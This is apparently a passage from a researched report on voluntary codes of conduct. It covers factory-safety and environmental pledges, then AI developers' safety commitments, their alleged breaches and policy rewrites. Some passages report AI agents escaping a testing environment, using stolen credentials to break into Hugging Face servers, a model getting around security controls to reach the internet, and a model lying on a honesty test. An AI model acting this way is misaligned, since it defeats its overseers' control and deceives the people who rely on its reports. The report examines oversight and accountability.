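The Alliance, the voluntary scheme, did at least as well on repairs as the Accord. When its five-year term ended in 2018, the Accord reported that factories had fixed 85% of the hazards it had first identified, according to LSE Business Review (2019). The Clean Clothes Campaign, which supports the Accord, later put the figure at 89% of more than 100,000 hazards. Just Style's *Bangladesh Alliance releases final factory safety report* gives the Alliance's own figures as 93% of all repairs and 90% of those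 most critical to life. By then, 428 of the Alliance's factories had completed every major item in their original repair plans.

These percentages aren't directly comparable. The Alliance reported its result in December 2018, about seven months after the Accord's first term ended. The Alliance had also removed 178 factories for lack of progress, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Bangladesh* (2018). If its final figure covers only the factories that remained, removing the others would have raised it without any additional repairs.

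The Alliance also used its main penalty, suspension, more freely than the Accord did. By September 2016 the Alliance had suspended 97 factories, or about 15% of those inspected, while the Accord had suspended 41, or about 3%. It is unclear whether that made workers safer. The threat of losing orders can get an owner to install a fire door, but an owner who has already lost them may sell to a less careful buyer and leave the building as it is.

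The contract probably still made a difference, because the Alliance might have done less without the Accord as a rival. Donaghey and Reinecke, who conducted 69 interviews, argue that the Accord forced the Alliance to "level up" because journalists and campaigners kept comparing the two. For instance, about nine months after its launch, the Alliance adopted a rule against punishing workers who refused to enter a dangerous building. This rule was narrower than the Accord's, which required only that a worker believe the building was unsafe.

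The contract had its clearest effect on the brands. The unions began arbitration against two of them in July and October 2016. According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (2018), the tribunal ruled in September 2017 that it could hear the claims. Both brands settled within about four months of that ruling, before a hearing planned for March 2018. The tribunal kept their names confidential and never decided whether they had broken the agreement.

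One brand agreed to pay $2.3 million after the unions accused it of delaying repairs to life-threatening hazards. The Independent's *Trade unions reach $2.3m settlement on Bangladeshi textile factory safety* reports that $2 million of this was for repairs at more than 150 factories, an average of at most about $13,000 per factory. The rest was to improve pay and conditions in supply chains. IndustriALL's *Bangladesh Accord arbitration cases* (2018), a statement by one of the two union federations, confirms that both brands in the arbitration met their settlement terms.

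The unions brought only two cases among more than 200 brands, but the other brands knew that the unions were willing to sue. The Alliance's agreement did not provide for arbitration, so the absence of cases against its members is not evidence that they behaved better. Workers can seldom enforce a company's own code in this way. When campaigners sued Walmart in California in 2007 over unpaid overtime, the company argued that the workers had no standing to sue because its code existed to protect its reputation.

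The Accord also gave workers more protection when they complained, at least if they had a union. Managers at one Dhaka factory forced out nine union members after they reported that the building was overloaded. The Accord investigated for six months and ordered the factory to rehire them with back pay or lose all its Accord customers, and the factory complied. The owner of another factory, BEO Apparel, closed the business rather than take workers back.

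The Alliance relied on a telephone helpline, which had received 98,580 calls by October 2016, roughly a fifth of them about safety, while the Accord received 67 formal complaints. The helpline was much easier to use than the Accord's complaint process, and the Alliance also paid workers faster when factories closed. But the Alliance left each brand to decide whether to keep buying from a factory that had punished someone for speaking up.

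Anner (2018), in *Binding Power*, credits the Accord with most of the dramatic improvement in building safety, though he criticises long delays in finishing the repairs. The evidence supports a narrower claim, because expert inspection and the threat of lost orders were enough to get most repairs done in both schemes. The Accord's legally enforceable contract gave the unions a way to make reluctant brands pay, and it probably pushed the weaker scheme to meet its commitments.

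### A pledge with almost none of the features

The US National Ski Areas Association launched its environmental charter, Sustainable Slopes, in 2000. Rivera and De Leon (2004), in *Is Greener Whiter?*, found that the charter had no specific environmental standards, no outside oversight and no penalty for poor performance. Among the western US ski areas they studied, members tended to get lower environmental ratings from outsiders than non-members. Ski areas were more likely to join if they faced closer federal oversight or stronger demands from state agencies, local environmental groups and public opinion, but this pressure seems to have done more to increase membership than to improve conduct.

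The association had a reasonable objection to the ratings. They came from the Ski Area Citizens' Coalition, a campaign group, and relied largely on its own estimates of the damage from resort expansion, while the charter focused on energy, water, waste and transport. The association's policy director, Geraldine Link, pointed out in SAM Magazine's *Academics, Areas Differ on Sustainable Slopes* (2004) that the researchers had criticised the charter for lacking independent audits while using unaudited data themselves. The researchers replied that no other outside ratings existed.

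The study is better evidence of which resorts signed up to Sustainable Slopes than of what the program achieved. On these ratings, a skier who took the logo as a sign of a greener resort would have been wrong more often than right. But the study doesn't show that the program failed to save energy or water, because a resort building hundreds of holiday homes could have scored badly and still cut its electricity use.

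After the criticism, the National Ski Areas Association (NSAA) considered awarding different levels of membership. SAM Magazine's *Clearing the Air on Sustainable Slopes* reported that outside certification was one way a resort might earn gold status. Auden Schendler, who ran environmental affairs at Aspen Skiing Company, hoped that resorts would be "embarrassed not to be at a higher level". More than 200 ski areas have now signed, and NSAA's *Sustainable Slopes* describes a badge programme for them. Badges could make differences between resorts easier to see, but only if someone checks that resorts have earned them.

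### What reviews of many programmes found

Reviews of many programmes suggest that the average voluntary pledge achieves little. Case studies from the United States, Europe and Japan, summarised in Resources, found effects ranging from zero to 28%. The highest figure came from the EPA's 33/50 Program, whose results researchers still dispute. The energy and climate programmes all had effects below 10%, typically near 5%.

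Stronger incentives raised the total improvement mainly by getting more companies to take part. They made only a small difference to how much each participant improved. This suggests that a large reward or penalty is not enough on its own to make a pledge binding. Energy may be a hard test of incentives, though, because companies already pay for every unit they use and have often made the cheapest savings.

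Potoski and Prakash are more hopeful. They list outside audits, public disclosure and sanctions as the main ways to stop members from cheating, and argue that a programme has to fit its industry and setting. When one Indian programme rated pulp and paper mills on their environmental performance, the largest and dirtiest mills improved significantly, but the cleanest did not. The responses of Gujarat's plants and the chemical plants in Responsible Care also depended on how dirty they were, so an average can hide a real effect on the worst performers.

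Aragón-Correa and colleagues are the most pessimistic. They conclude that legal requirements usually have a strong effect on companies' environmental performance, while voluntary programmes alone seldom improve it significantly. Companies that adopt a code early often do better than non-members, but much of their advantage may predate the code. Companies that join late tend to do so for the reputation.

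The conclusion is plausible, but Aragón-Correa and colleagues misreport a relevant study in their review. They cite King and Lenox as showing that companies known for good environmental performance were more likely to join a voluntary programme, but King and Lenox found that dirtier companies were more likely to join Responsible Care. Aragón-Correa and colleagues also acknowledge that most researchers have studied one law or one code at a time. Such studies can't show whether a code works better when a regulator backs it, a combination that INPO's history suggests is important.

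### How much can six cases prove?

Seven features that are each present or absent can combine in 128 ways, and the table contains only six cases. Even with perfect records, six cases are far too few to measure how much each feature contributes or to identify which features work only in combination.

The cases are also famous. Cigarette makers drew attention because they committed a historic fraud and left a vast archive, and INPO did because people thought it had succeeded. Researchers are much less likely to study a trade association whose code worked or failed without much notice. The table may therefore make both success and failure look more dramatic than they usually are.

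The outcomes are also measured on different scales. Researchers measured toxic releases at chemical plants, forest loss in Chile and carbon dioxide emissions from new cars. The evidence on reactors is mostly output and unplanned shutdowns, and in Bangladesh it is the share of repairs completed, which doesn't measure lives saved. So "probably" in INPO's column and "yes in Chile" in FSC's rest on very different kinds of evidence.

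Hindsight also affects the table's entries, because anyone filling them in already knows how each case turned out and may call a penalty "real" because the company gave in. A fairer test would have one group of researchers score the codes on their written rules and another group, who had not seen the scores, measure what the companies did.

Comparisons within a single industry deserve the most weight because the companies differ in fewer other ways. The Gujarat comparison is the strongest, since the researchers randomly chose which plants got the new audits. The Chile and Bangladesh comparisons are weaker because companies chose their own schemes, but they are still more informative than comparing a cigarette maker with a nuclear utility.

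## How well have AI developers kept their public safety commitments?

AI developers have published most of the documents they promised, though some were late or lacked detail. It is much harder to tell whether they do what the documents describe. Critics have accused xAI, OpenAI and Google of breaking their own rules when releasing models, and all three have defended their releases. Nearly all the evidence comes from what the companies chose to publish, so good and bad scores alike are hard to trust.

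### What the companies promised

In July 2023 seven companies made voluntary commitments to the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Apple followed in July 2024. The text of the pledge, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), contains eight commitments:

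- Have people inside and outside the company attack its models to find dangers, such as help with weapons or hacking. The industry calls this red-teaming.
- Share information about risks with governments and other companies.
- Protect unreleased model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. A thief who has them can run the model.
- Reward outsiders who find and report flaws.
- Help people recognise AI-generated sound and images, for instance with watermarks.
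- Publish a report on each significant new model's abilities, limits and safety tests.
- Give priority to research on harms to society, such as discrimination and loss of privacy.
- Build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

The promises about particular models covered only those "more powerful than the current industry frontier", which the text illustrated with GPT-4 and Claude 2. They cover nearly every leading model since July 2023 if "current" meant that month, but they exclude any model that only matched its rivals if it meant the day of release. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the White House changed the wording in September to cover any model stronger than the company's own previous best. The White House set no deadlines and created no way to monitor compliance.

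At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to a second, more demanding set of promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced. The signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu. Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai joined in February 2025, according to MLex (2025).

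Each company agreed to publish a frontier safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework is a policy for testing its models for severe risks and responding to any it finds. According to AGORA's copy of the text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a framework had to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. If the company could not do so, it promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Companies also agreed to report publicly on how they were implementing these commitments, except where doing so would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information. They could change their approach if they published their reasons.

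### What companies could show for their White House promises

Wang and colleagues turned the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and applied them to all 16 signatories. They used only material the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 52%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, although the paper's detailed results show Anthropic and Microsoft with the same score. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored 13%.

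Small differences between companies' scores mean little. Two of the researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 76% of them before discussing the rest. Random yes-or-no scoring would produce agreement on about half. Each indicator is worth 3.3 points, so a different judgement on one indicator could close the gap between Google's 80% and OpenAI's 83%.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. The researchers gave a zero whenever they found no public evidence that a company had met an indicator, so a company that met all 30 indicators but documented only 15 would score 50%, the same as a company that met only 15 and documented them all. Of the eight commitments, only the sixth was a promise to publish reports on models. Companies also have good reason not to disclose how they detect spies among their staff.

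Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that companies that make public promises should show publicly how they keep them. At least one company met each of the three indicators on weights, so some disclosure is evidently possible. Secrecy about weights also can't explain most of the low scores, because even if every signatory had secretly met all three indicators, the overall average would rise by only about 8 points, to roughly 61%.

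The method can also give companies too much credit. Companies averaged 92% on watermarking partly because many don't make audio or image models and got the points automatically. Every company got a point for joining a forum to share information because all of them belonged to the same government consortium. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child safety groups, although encryption on its platform prevents the detection of some abuse.

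A 2024 check by the news site Transformer, a year after the first companies signed, shows that some of the White House commitments required little. In the article, *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman said that most companies were technically meeting most of their commitments, but often weakly. He thought the promise to reward people who report flaws was worded so loosely that a company could exclude many problems with its models and still arguably keep it. He also said that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, a danger the White House text mentions. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous hacking abilities, which could be a precursor to self-copying.

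Stein-Perlman said that OpenAI's bug bounty excluded problems with its models, but Wang and colleagues gave the company full marks for bug bounties. They may have applied a looser standard, or the programme may have changed by the end of the year.

Neither check shows whether the pledge changed what companies did. The six highest scorers all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association, and the first companies to sign scored well above those that joined later. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments already suited the early signatories' businesses. Signing may therefore have helped identify companies that were already more careful, without changing how they behaved.

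### Who published a safety framework?

The promise to publish a framework by February 2025 is much easier to check. That month The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported that most of the original 16 signatories, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had not fully kept it. By March there were 20 signatories, 12 of which had published a safety policy, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

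One of the 12 was xAI, whose first version consisted largely of placeholders. xAI published a fuller version in August, six months after its own deadline, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article based on The Midas Project's monitoring.

The other eight were IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.ai. None of them had published a framework by November 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), though MiniMax and 01.ai had signed only days before the deadline. METR's latest full count, in December, still listed the same 12. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reported that Zhipu, now called Z.ai, had no published framework, and said Mistral should publish a full one.

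Some of the companies that have not published a framework could argue that they had nothing to put in one. The Seoul commitments cover only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, and IBM and Samsung, for instance, are not competing to build such models, though the companies knew this when they signed.

Some of the published frameworks did not include everything the companies had promised. METR's December list shows which frameworks contained three elements close to the core of the Seoul text.

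| Company | Thresholds for dangerous abilities | Conditions for halting release | Conditions for halting development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon, xAI | Yes | Yes | No |
| Magic | Yes | No | Yes |
| Naver | No | Yes | No |
| Nvidia | No | No | Yes |
| Cohere | No | No | No |

Only six of the 20 signatories had published a framework with all three. Some of the others may still have kept their word, because the Seoul text also allows a company to base its thresholds on estimates of risk instead of a model's abilities. The six included the best-known American developers except xAI. But in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds, and other leading developers have weakened similar promises.

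### How good were the promises?

A company can keep a weak promise perfectly, so scores for the frameworks need separate treatment from scores for conduct.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 published frameworks against 65 criteria, many of them adapted from nuclear power, aviation and other dangerous industries. Scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. Anthropic's score means that it had committed on paper to about a third of what the researchers, who worked at the nonprofit SaferAI, thought a developer should do. The scores don't measure whether companies kept their commitments.

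Low scores are unsurprising when the standard comes from industries with decades of practice. But Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it matched the best commitment any of the 12 had made on each criterion. Most of the companies could therefore have promised much more just by copying commitments that others had already made.

The vagueness of the frameworks is a bigger problem for anyone trying to check them. The Seoul text required that the company or outsiders be able to "assess whether thresholds have been breached." Yet every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Most said they "may consider" important steps such as a pause, or would take them "as appropriate". Several measured their own risks against what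 competitors were doing, which would let standards slip across the whole industry. As with the cigarette makers' promise to support research, it would be hard to tell when a company had broken such a commitment.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce the risks of advanced AI, gives AI companies grades that combine their promises with their conduct. In July 2026, its panel of seven experts gave Anthropic's safety framework a B-, OpenAI's a C+ and Google DeepMind's a C. DeepSeek and Mistral got an F. The institute also concluded that stated commitments at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI were an "unreliable proxy for actual safety practice", partly because of the contrast between what their leaders say in public and how the companies lobby on legislation. That contrast is a fair reason for suspicion, but it doesn't show that any of the three broke a particular promise.

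### Alleged breaches

xAI made the most precise promise and so faced the simplest accusation. Its framework of August 2025 said that it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. xAI answered that the limit didn't apply because the model was designed for coding. Gallagher replies that loss of control may be a greater danger with a model that takes actions on its own, as coding models do.

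Unless the framework exempted coding models, this looks like a breach. But according to METR, the framework described its thresholds as ones that xAI "may utilize", which gave the company some discretion. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, just under the limit. The limit may have begun to influence how xAI trained its models, or the company may have trained this model to do well on the test.

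In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated "High" for hacking ability. Critics said OpenAI's framework required models with that rating to have safeguards against misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims the developer didn't intend. OpenAI wrote in the introduction to its safety report that it was activating the associated safeguards, but acknowledged on page 29 that they might not appear to meet the required standard.

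OpenAI said in its defence that its framework was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require those safeguards only for a model that could also work independently over long periods, and it did not think this one could. Two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, found no ambiguity in the text. The defence is weak even on OpenAI's reading. The company also said it had no robust way to test for that kind of independence, so it couldn't be confident that the model lacked it.

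The same month, Google released an update to Gemini 3 Deep Think, a reasoning mode. It scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, the model Google said it ran on. Google's framework called for new safety evaluations after any "material increase in performance". A spokesperson first told The Midas Project that the older model's evaluations applied, then added that Google had run further evaluations and that these confirmed the update was safe. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, with separate safety documentation, seven days after the update. Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had been running on that model all along.

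The suspicion is reasonable but unproven. If Google did the extra evaluations, it may have kept its promise as written, since the quoted commitment was to evaluate the model, not to publish the results. Nobody outside the company can tell whether it did them, and Google's change of answer makes its account harder to trust.

Google had faced a related complaint in 2025, when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro before publishing its model card, the document that describes a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. Google called the release experimental. It had promised the White House that it would publish such a report for every significant public release, without specifying when. A late report arguably keeps that promise, but people who might have objected to the release couldn't read the report until the public was already using the model.

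These cases can't show how often developers break their promises, because the Midas Project looks for violations and Gallagher doesn't count the releases that complied. They do show that developers decide what unclear wording means. OpenAI and xAI each interpreted their own rules in favour of releasing the model, and nobody outside the companies had the power to overrule them beforehand.

### Who can detect a breach?

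An outsider can see whether a framework exists, when a model card appears and whether a published score exceeds a published limit. The accusations against xAI, OpenAI and Google all began with something the companies had made public. A company that set no numerical limit and published no test results would have been much harder to criticize. Lenox warned of the same problem with pollution figures.

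Other breaches, such as cutting tests short or ignoring a bad result, would be visible only to employees. In 2024 an OpenAI whistleblower told the *Washington Post* that "we basically failed at the process," saying the company had rushed testing of GPT-4o into a single week and planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe.

Formal checks inside the companies are weak. Seven of the 12 frameworks that Stelling and colleagues examined got no points for internal audit. The Future of Life Institute found it unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release without executives' agreement, and urged OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to overrule its safety advisory group. According to an AI-generated summary, OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), OpenAI dissolved the team that monitored its models for catastrophic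 risks in August 2026 and gave the work to other groups. This could bring safety staff closer to the people building the models, but it could also leave nobody clearly responsible for stopping a release.

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident did not clearly breach either the White House or the Seoul commitments. The White House promises on testing and reporting concerned public releases. The Seoul commitments cover a model's whole life, but misjudging a risk after an honest assessment would not necessarily break them.

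OpenAI allowed researchers from two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, to examine its internal records of the attack. Their report described the scale of the attack and how badly the agents had behaved, which outsiders could hardly have learned without that access. But the researchers called their investigation "brief", according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). On 12 September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to expand outside evaluators' access.

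### The dismissals at OpenAI

About three weeks later, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety employees, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Associated Press report on ABC News, 9 October 2026).

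The three dispute this, and each describes a different reason for being dismissed:

- Korbak says OpenAI told him, without details and not in writing, that the problem was the way he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- Balesni says OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He says he never shared the company's intellectual property and removed sensitive details from documents before passing them on.
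- Jasmine Wang says OpenAI accused her of reading an executive's email. She had received access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, which it failed to do. She says she opened one sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.

Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. In their joint letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny leaking a story about OpenAI's models to the press. They say the company was still developing its rules for the Hugging Face investigation during the work.

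OpenAI has not published its evidence against the three safety team members it dismissed. It told NPR that all three had violated policies more than once and that the misconduct went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. According to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, OpenAI described a pattern of misconduct and did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident. METR declined to comment.

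The public record doesn't settle who is right. OpenAI may be withholding details about former employees that it can't fairly disclose, and the three have an obvious interest in presenting themselves well. Both accounts could also be partly true. Someone whose job is to brief outside investigators during a crisis could break a confidentiality rule while trying to do that job properly, especially if the rule was new or unclear.

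Whatever OpenAI's motive, the dismissals could make future breaches harder to detect. Outside evaluators need employees to tell them where to look, and employees who saw METR's contact lose his job may say less. The three dismissed employees, who are not neutral witnesses, say their former colleagues are already afraid to speak. The engineers at Peach Bottom could go to a nuclear regulator, but OpenAI's employees have no equivalent.

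OpenAI says it agrees with the letter's recommendations and still intends to bring in outside evaluators. Korbak and colleagues asked it to give those evaluators the continuing, employee-like access that Altman had promised, and to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI could publish such rules without discussing the three dismissals.

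## Why have AI developers rewritten their own safety policies?

Anthropic, which has published the most about its reasons, says that pausing development alone could lead to a worse outcome by leaving AI development to less careful companies. In February 2026 it dropped its strictest promise, which was to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. Critics answer that a promise never restrained a company that withdrew it before keeping it required any sacrifice. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already written exceptions for rivals' conduct into their own policies.

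### From a promise to pause to a set of public goals

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, before any other company had a frontier safety framework. The policy sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels and required higher levels for more dangerous models, such as one that could help someone make a biological weapon. The company wrote that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with the safety procedures, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

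Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (May 2025) still opened by calling the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, splits the company's safeguards into two lists. One contains measures Anthropic plans to take whatever its rivals do, such as keeping its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons. The other contains stricter measures that it recommends to the whole industry, such as security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model. Anthropic wrote of the stricter measures, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

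In place of the old promise, Anthropic added:

- A Frontier Safety Roadmap of things it intends to achieve. It called these "not hard commitments but rather public goals".
- Risk Reports every three to six months, in which it explains why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the dangers.
- External review of a Risk Report, but only if the report covers a model that could dramatically speed up AI research and the company has cut so much from the public version that readers can't judge it.
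- An appendix on what it will do in response to competitors' conduct.

The company has revised the policy four more times since then. The table draws on the change log in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026). Anthropic (2026) still listed that version as the latest on 2 December.

| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Replaced pre-set tests with a broader argument for safety, and allowed six months between full evaluations instead of three |
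| 2.1 | March 2025 | Dropped a promise to define the tests for the next safety level in advance |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Excluded theft by sophisticated insiders from a security standard |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Dropped the promise to pause, and added the roadmap, reports and appendix |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Stated that the company may pause even when the appendix does not require it |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Let the company's trustees demand external reviews and approve the reviewers |
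| 3.3 | May 2026 | Revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Revised the threshold for automated AI research, and limited the full Risk Reports to a group of at least 200 employees |

Some of Anthropic's changes to its safety policy tightened it, especially version 3.2. But the company changed the rule on insiders in the same month that it first applied the relevant security standard. It explained that few employees could steal a model and that the dangers in question did not depend much on theft.

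Anthropic also raised its threshold for AI research as its models were getting close to it. Under version 2.2 of its policy, if a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company had to explain how it had reduced the risks of misalignment. On 10 February 2026, it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that point, but admitted that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult". It published a report on the model's risks anyway. Two weeks later, it replaced the threshold with a higher one, which a model would meet if it could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year.

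In July Anthropic added that steady or slowing progress would not count as crossing the threshold, even if progress would have been far slower without AI tools. It made this change because it wanted to detect runaway self-improvement, and a steady trend might continue without accelerating. These details could soon matter, because in November METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with much of the gain due to AI. METR's measure is narrower than the policy's and has a different baseline, so the estimate doesn't show that Anthropic has crossed the threshold.

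### The company's case

Anthropic's main argument is that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused could no longer do useful safety research. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

Suppose, for illustration, that five developers each create a 2% risk of catastrophe, or roughly 10% together. If one pauses, the total falls to about 8%. But if the other four each become a quarter riskier without the paused company's research and example, the total returns to about 10%. Whether a lone pause reduces the total risk therefore depends on how much the pausing company influences its rivals, which Anthropic did not estimate in the policy.

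Anthropic also found thresholds harder to apply than it had expected. In a post released with version 3.0 of its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" in which it could not tell whether a model was dangerous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests alone didn't show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial that it supported also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards in doubtful cases, but found that its uncertainty left it with a weak case for asking governments or other companies to act.

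Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company also rewrote its policy because a developer that must pause once it declares a threshold crossed has an incentive not to declare it.

A company acting alone may also be unable to put some of the higher safeguards in place. The research organisation RAND has described a level of security meant to stop the most capable state hackers, and judged it "currently not possible" without help from national security agencies. Anthropic had hoped that governments would step in by the time it needed such protection, but politicians became more interested in competitiveness and growth. Anthropic could have technically kept its promise by defining the higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but it said this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

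Anthropic says its old policy changed its conduct. To meet one safety level, the company built filters that block dangerous requests, and it kept them in version 3.0 of the policy. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the policy's first version.

### The critics' case

Anthropic's promise to pause never clearly constrained the company. Anthropic says it implemented the safeguards for its existing models "at reasonable costs". It withdrew the promise before reaching the levels where keeping it might have been very expensive.

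Anthropic wrote in February that it had recognised from the beginning that some later safeguards would probably be "difficult or impossible" to achieve alone. It already had competitors in 2023, so if pausing alone was unwise, it could have explained that before other companies modelled their frameworks on its policy and legislators borrowed from those frameworks.

Anthropic's safety policy contained an exception that a careful reader could have found. Under the first version, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. Version 2.0 widened the exception to cover cases where any other developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund conclude that the promise was always conditional, but that Anthropic gave many people the impression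 that it was binding and failed to correct them. The exception partly defends Anthropic against the charge of bad faith, but it also supports the critics' claim that the promise was weaker than it sounded.

A pause would have sent governments a costly signal that a leading developer thought the danger was real. Williams and Freund doubt that a Risk Report could do the same, even if Anthropic called the risk unacceptably high in the report and then went ahead anyway. They also worry that rivals will copy the weaker promise without also publishing the new reports. They think Anthropic could have made more commitments on its own, such as minimum spending on its safety goals, and that if it believes only collective action will work, it should campaign harder for regulation.

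After closer study, Williams and Freund came to see Anthropic's rewritten safety policy more favourably, because they would rather a company admit its limits than retain a promise it won't fulfil. That preference seems right for anyone trying to predict what Anthropic will do. But they also concede much of the critics' case, since they had already thought the company was unlikely to pause.

### The November 2026 statement

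On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It says that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI but is racing to build it first, and accuses the company of using "safety branding" to win over investors, employees and the public "even as it has quietly weakened its safety pledges". *‘Not a safe AI company’: MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Center specifically cited the dropped commitments to pause, and also accused the company of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills. More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, according to the Center's newsletter, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

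It is fair to say that Anthropic weakened its promise to pause, but it announced the new version of its policy and published its reasons.

The number of signatures is not strong evidence about the policy. Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI built as fast as possible, signed alongside the heads of groups that campaign for a pause, and they are unlikely to share the same objection to the policy. Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute also signed, so the statement is not wholly independent of those groups' assessments of AI companies.

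The organisers acknowledge that Anthropic's rivals are in the same race, but they single out Anthropic because it presents itself as the safety company. A developer that never promised to pause has no such pledge to weaken, so other companies may learn from the episode to promise less.

### A delay that no promise required

Twelve days after the statement, Anthropic announced that it was delaying the training of its next model anyway. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, wrote that he was postponing the first stage from November to January. He had already called on the industry to slow down in September's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that no particular incident prompted the delay, and that Amodei will extend it if he isn't satisfied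 with progress on safety.

Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to improve later models, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). Its CEO, Dario Amodei, wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days (Parekh, 2026, *AI*). OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security controls and reached the internet.

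The delay is evidence that Anthropic will slow down without being forced to. Amodei called six weeks "substantial", because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But outsiders can't tell how much the delay set Anthropic back, since only the company knows whether the model was ready to train in November. Investors do not seem to have minded. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, though other news may have contributed.

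The decision also reveals a gap in the company's February argument, which applies mainly to pauses long enough for rivals to take the lead. If Anthropic can stop alone for six weeks, it could have promised delays of about that length, and kept that promise, instead of dropping the whole commitment.

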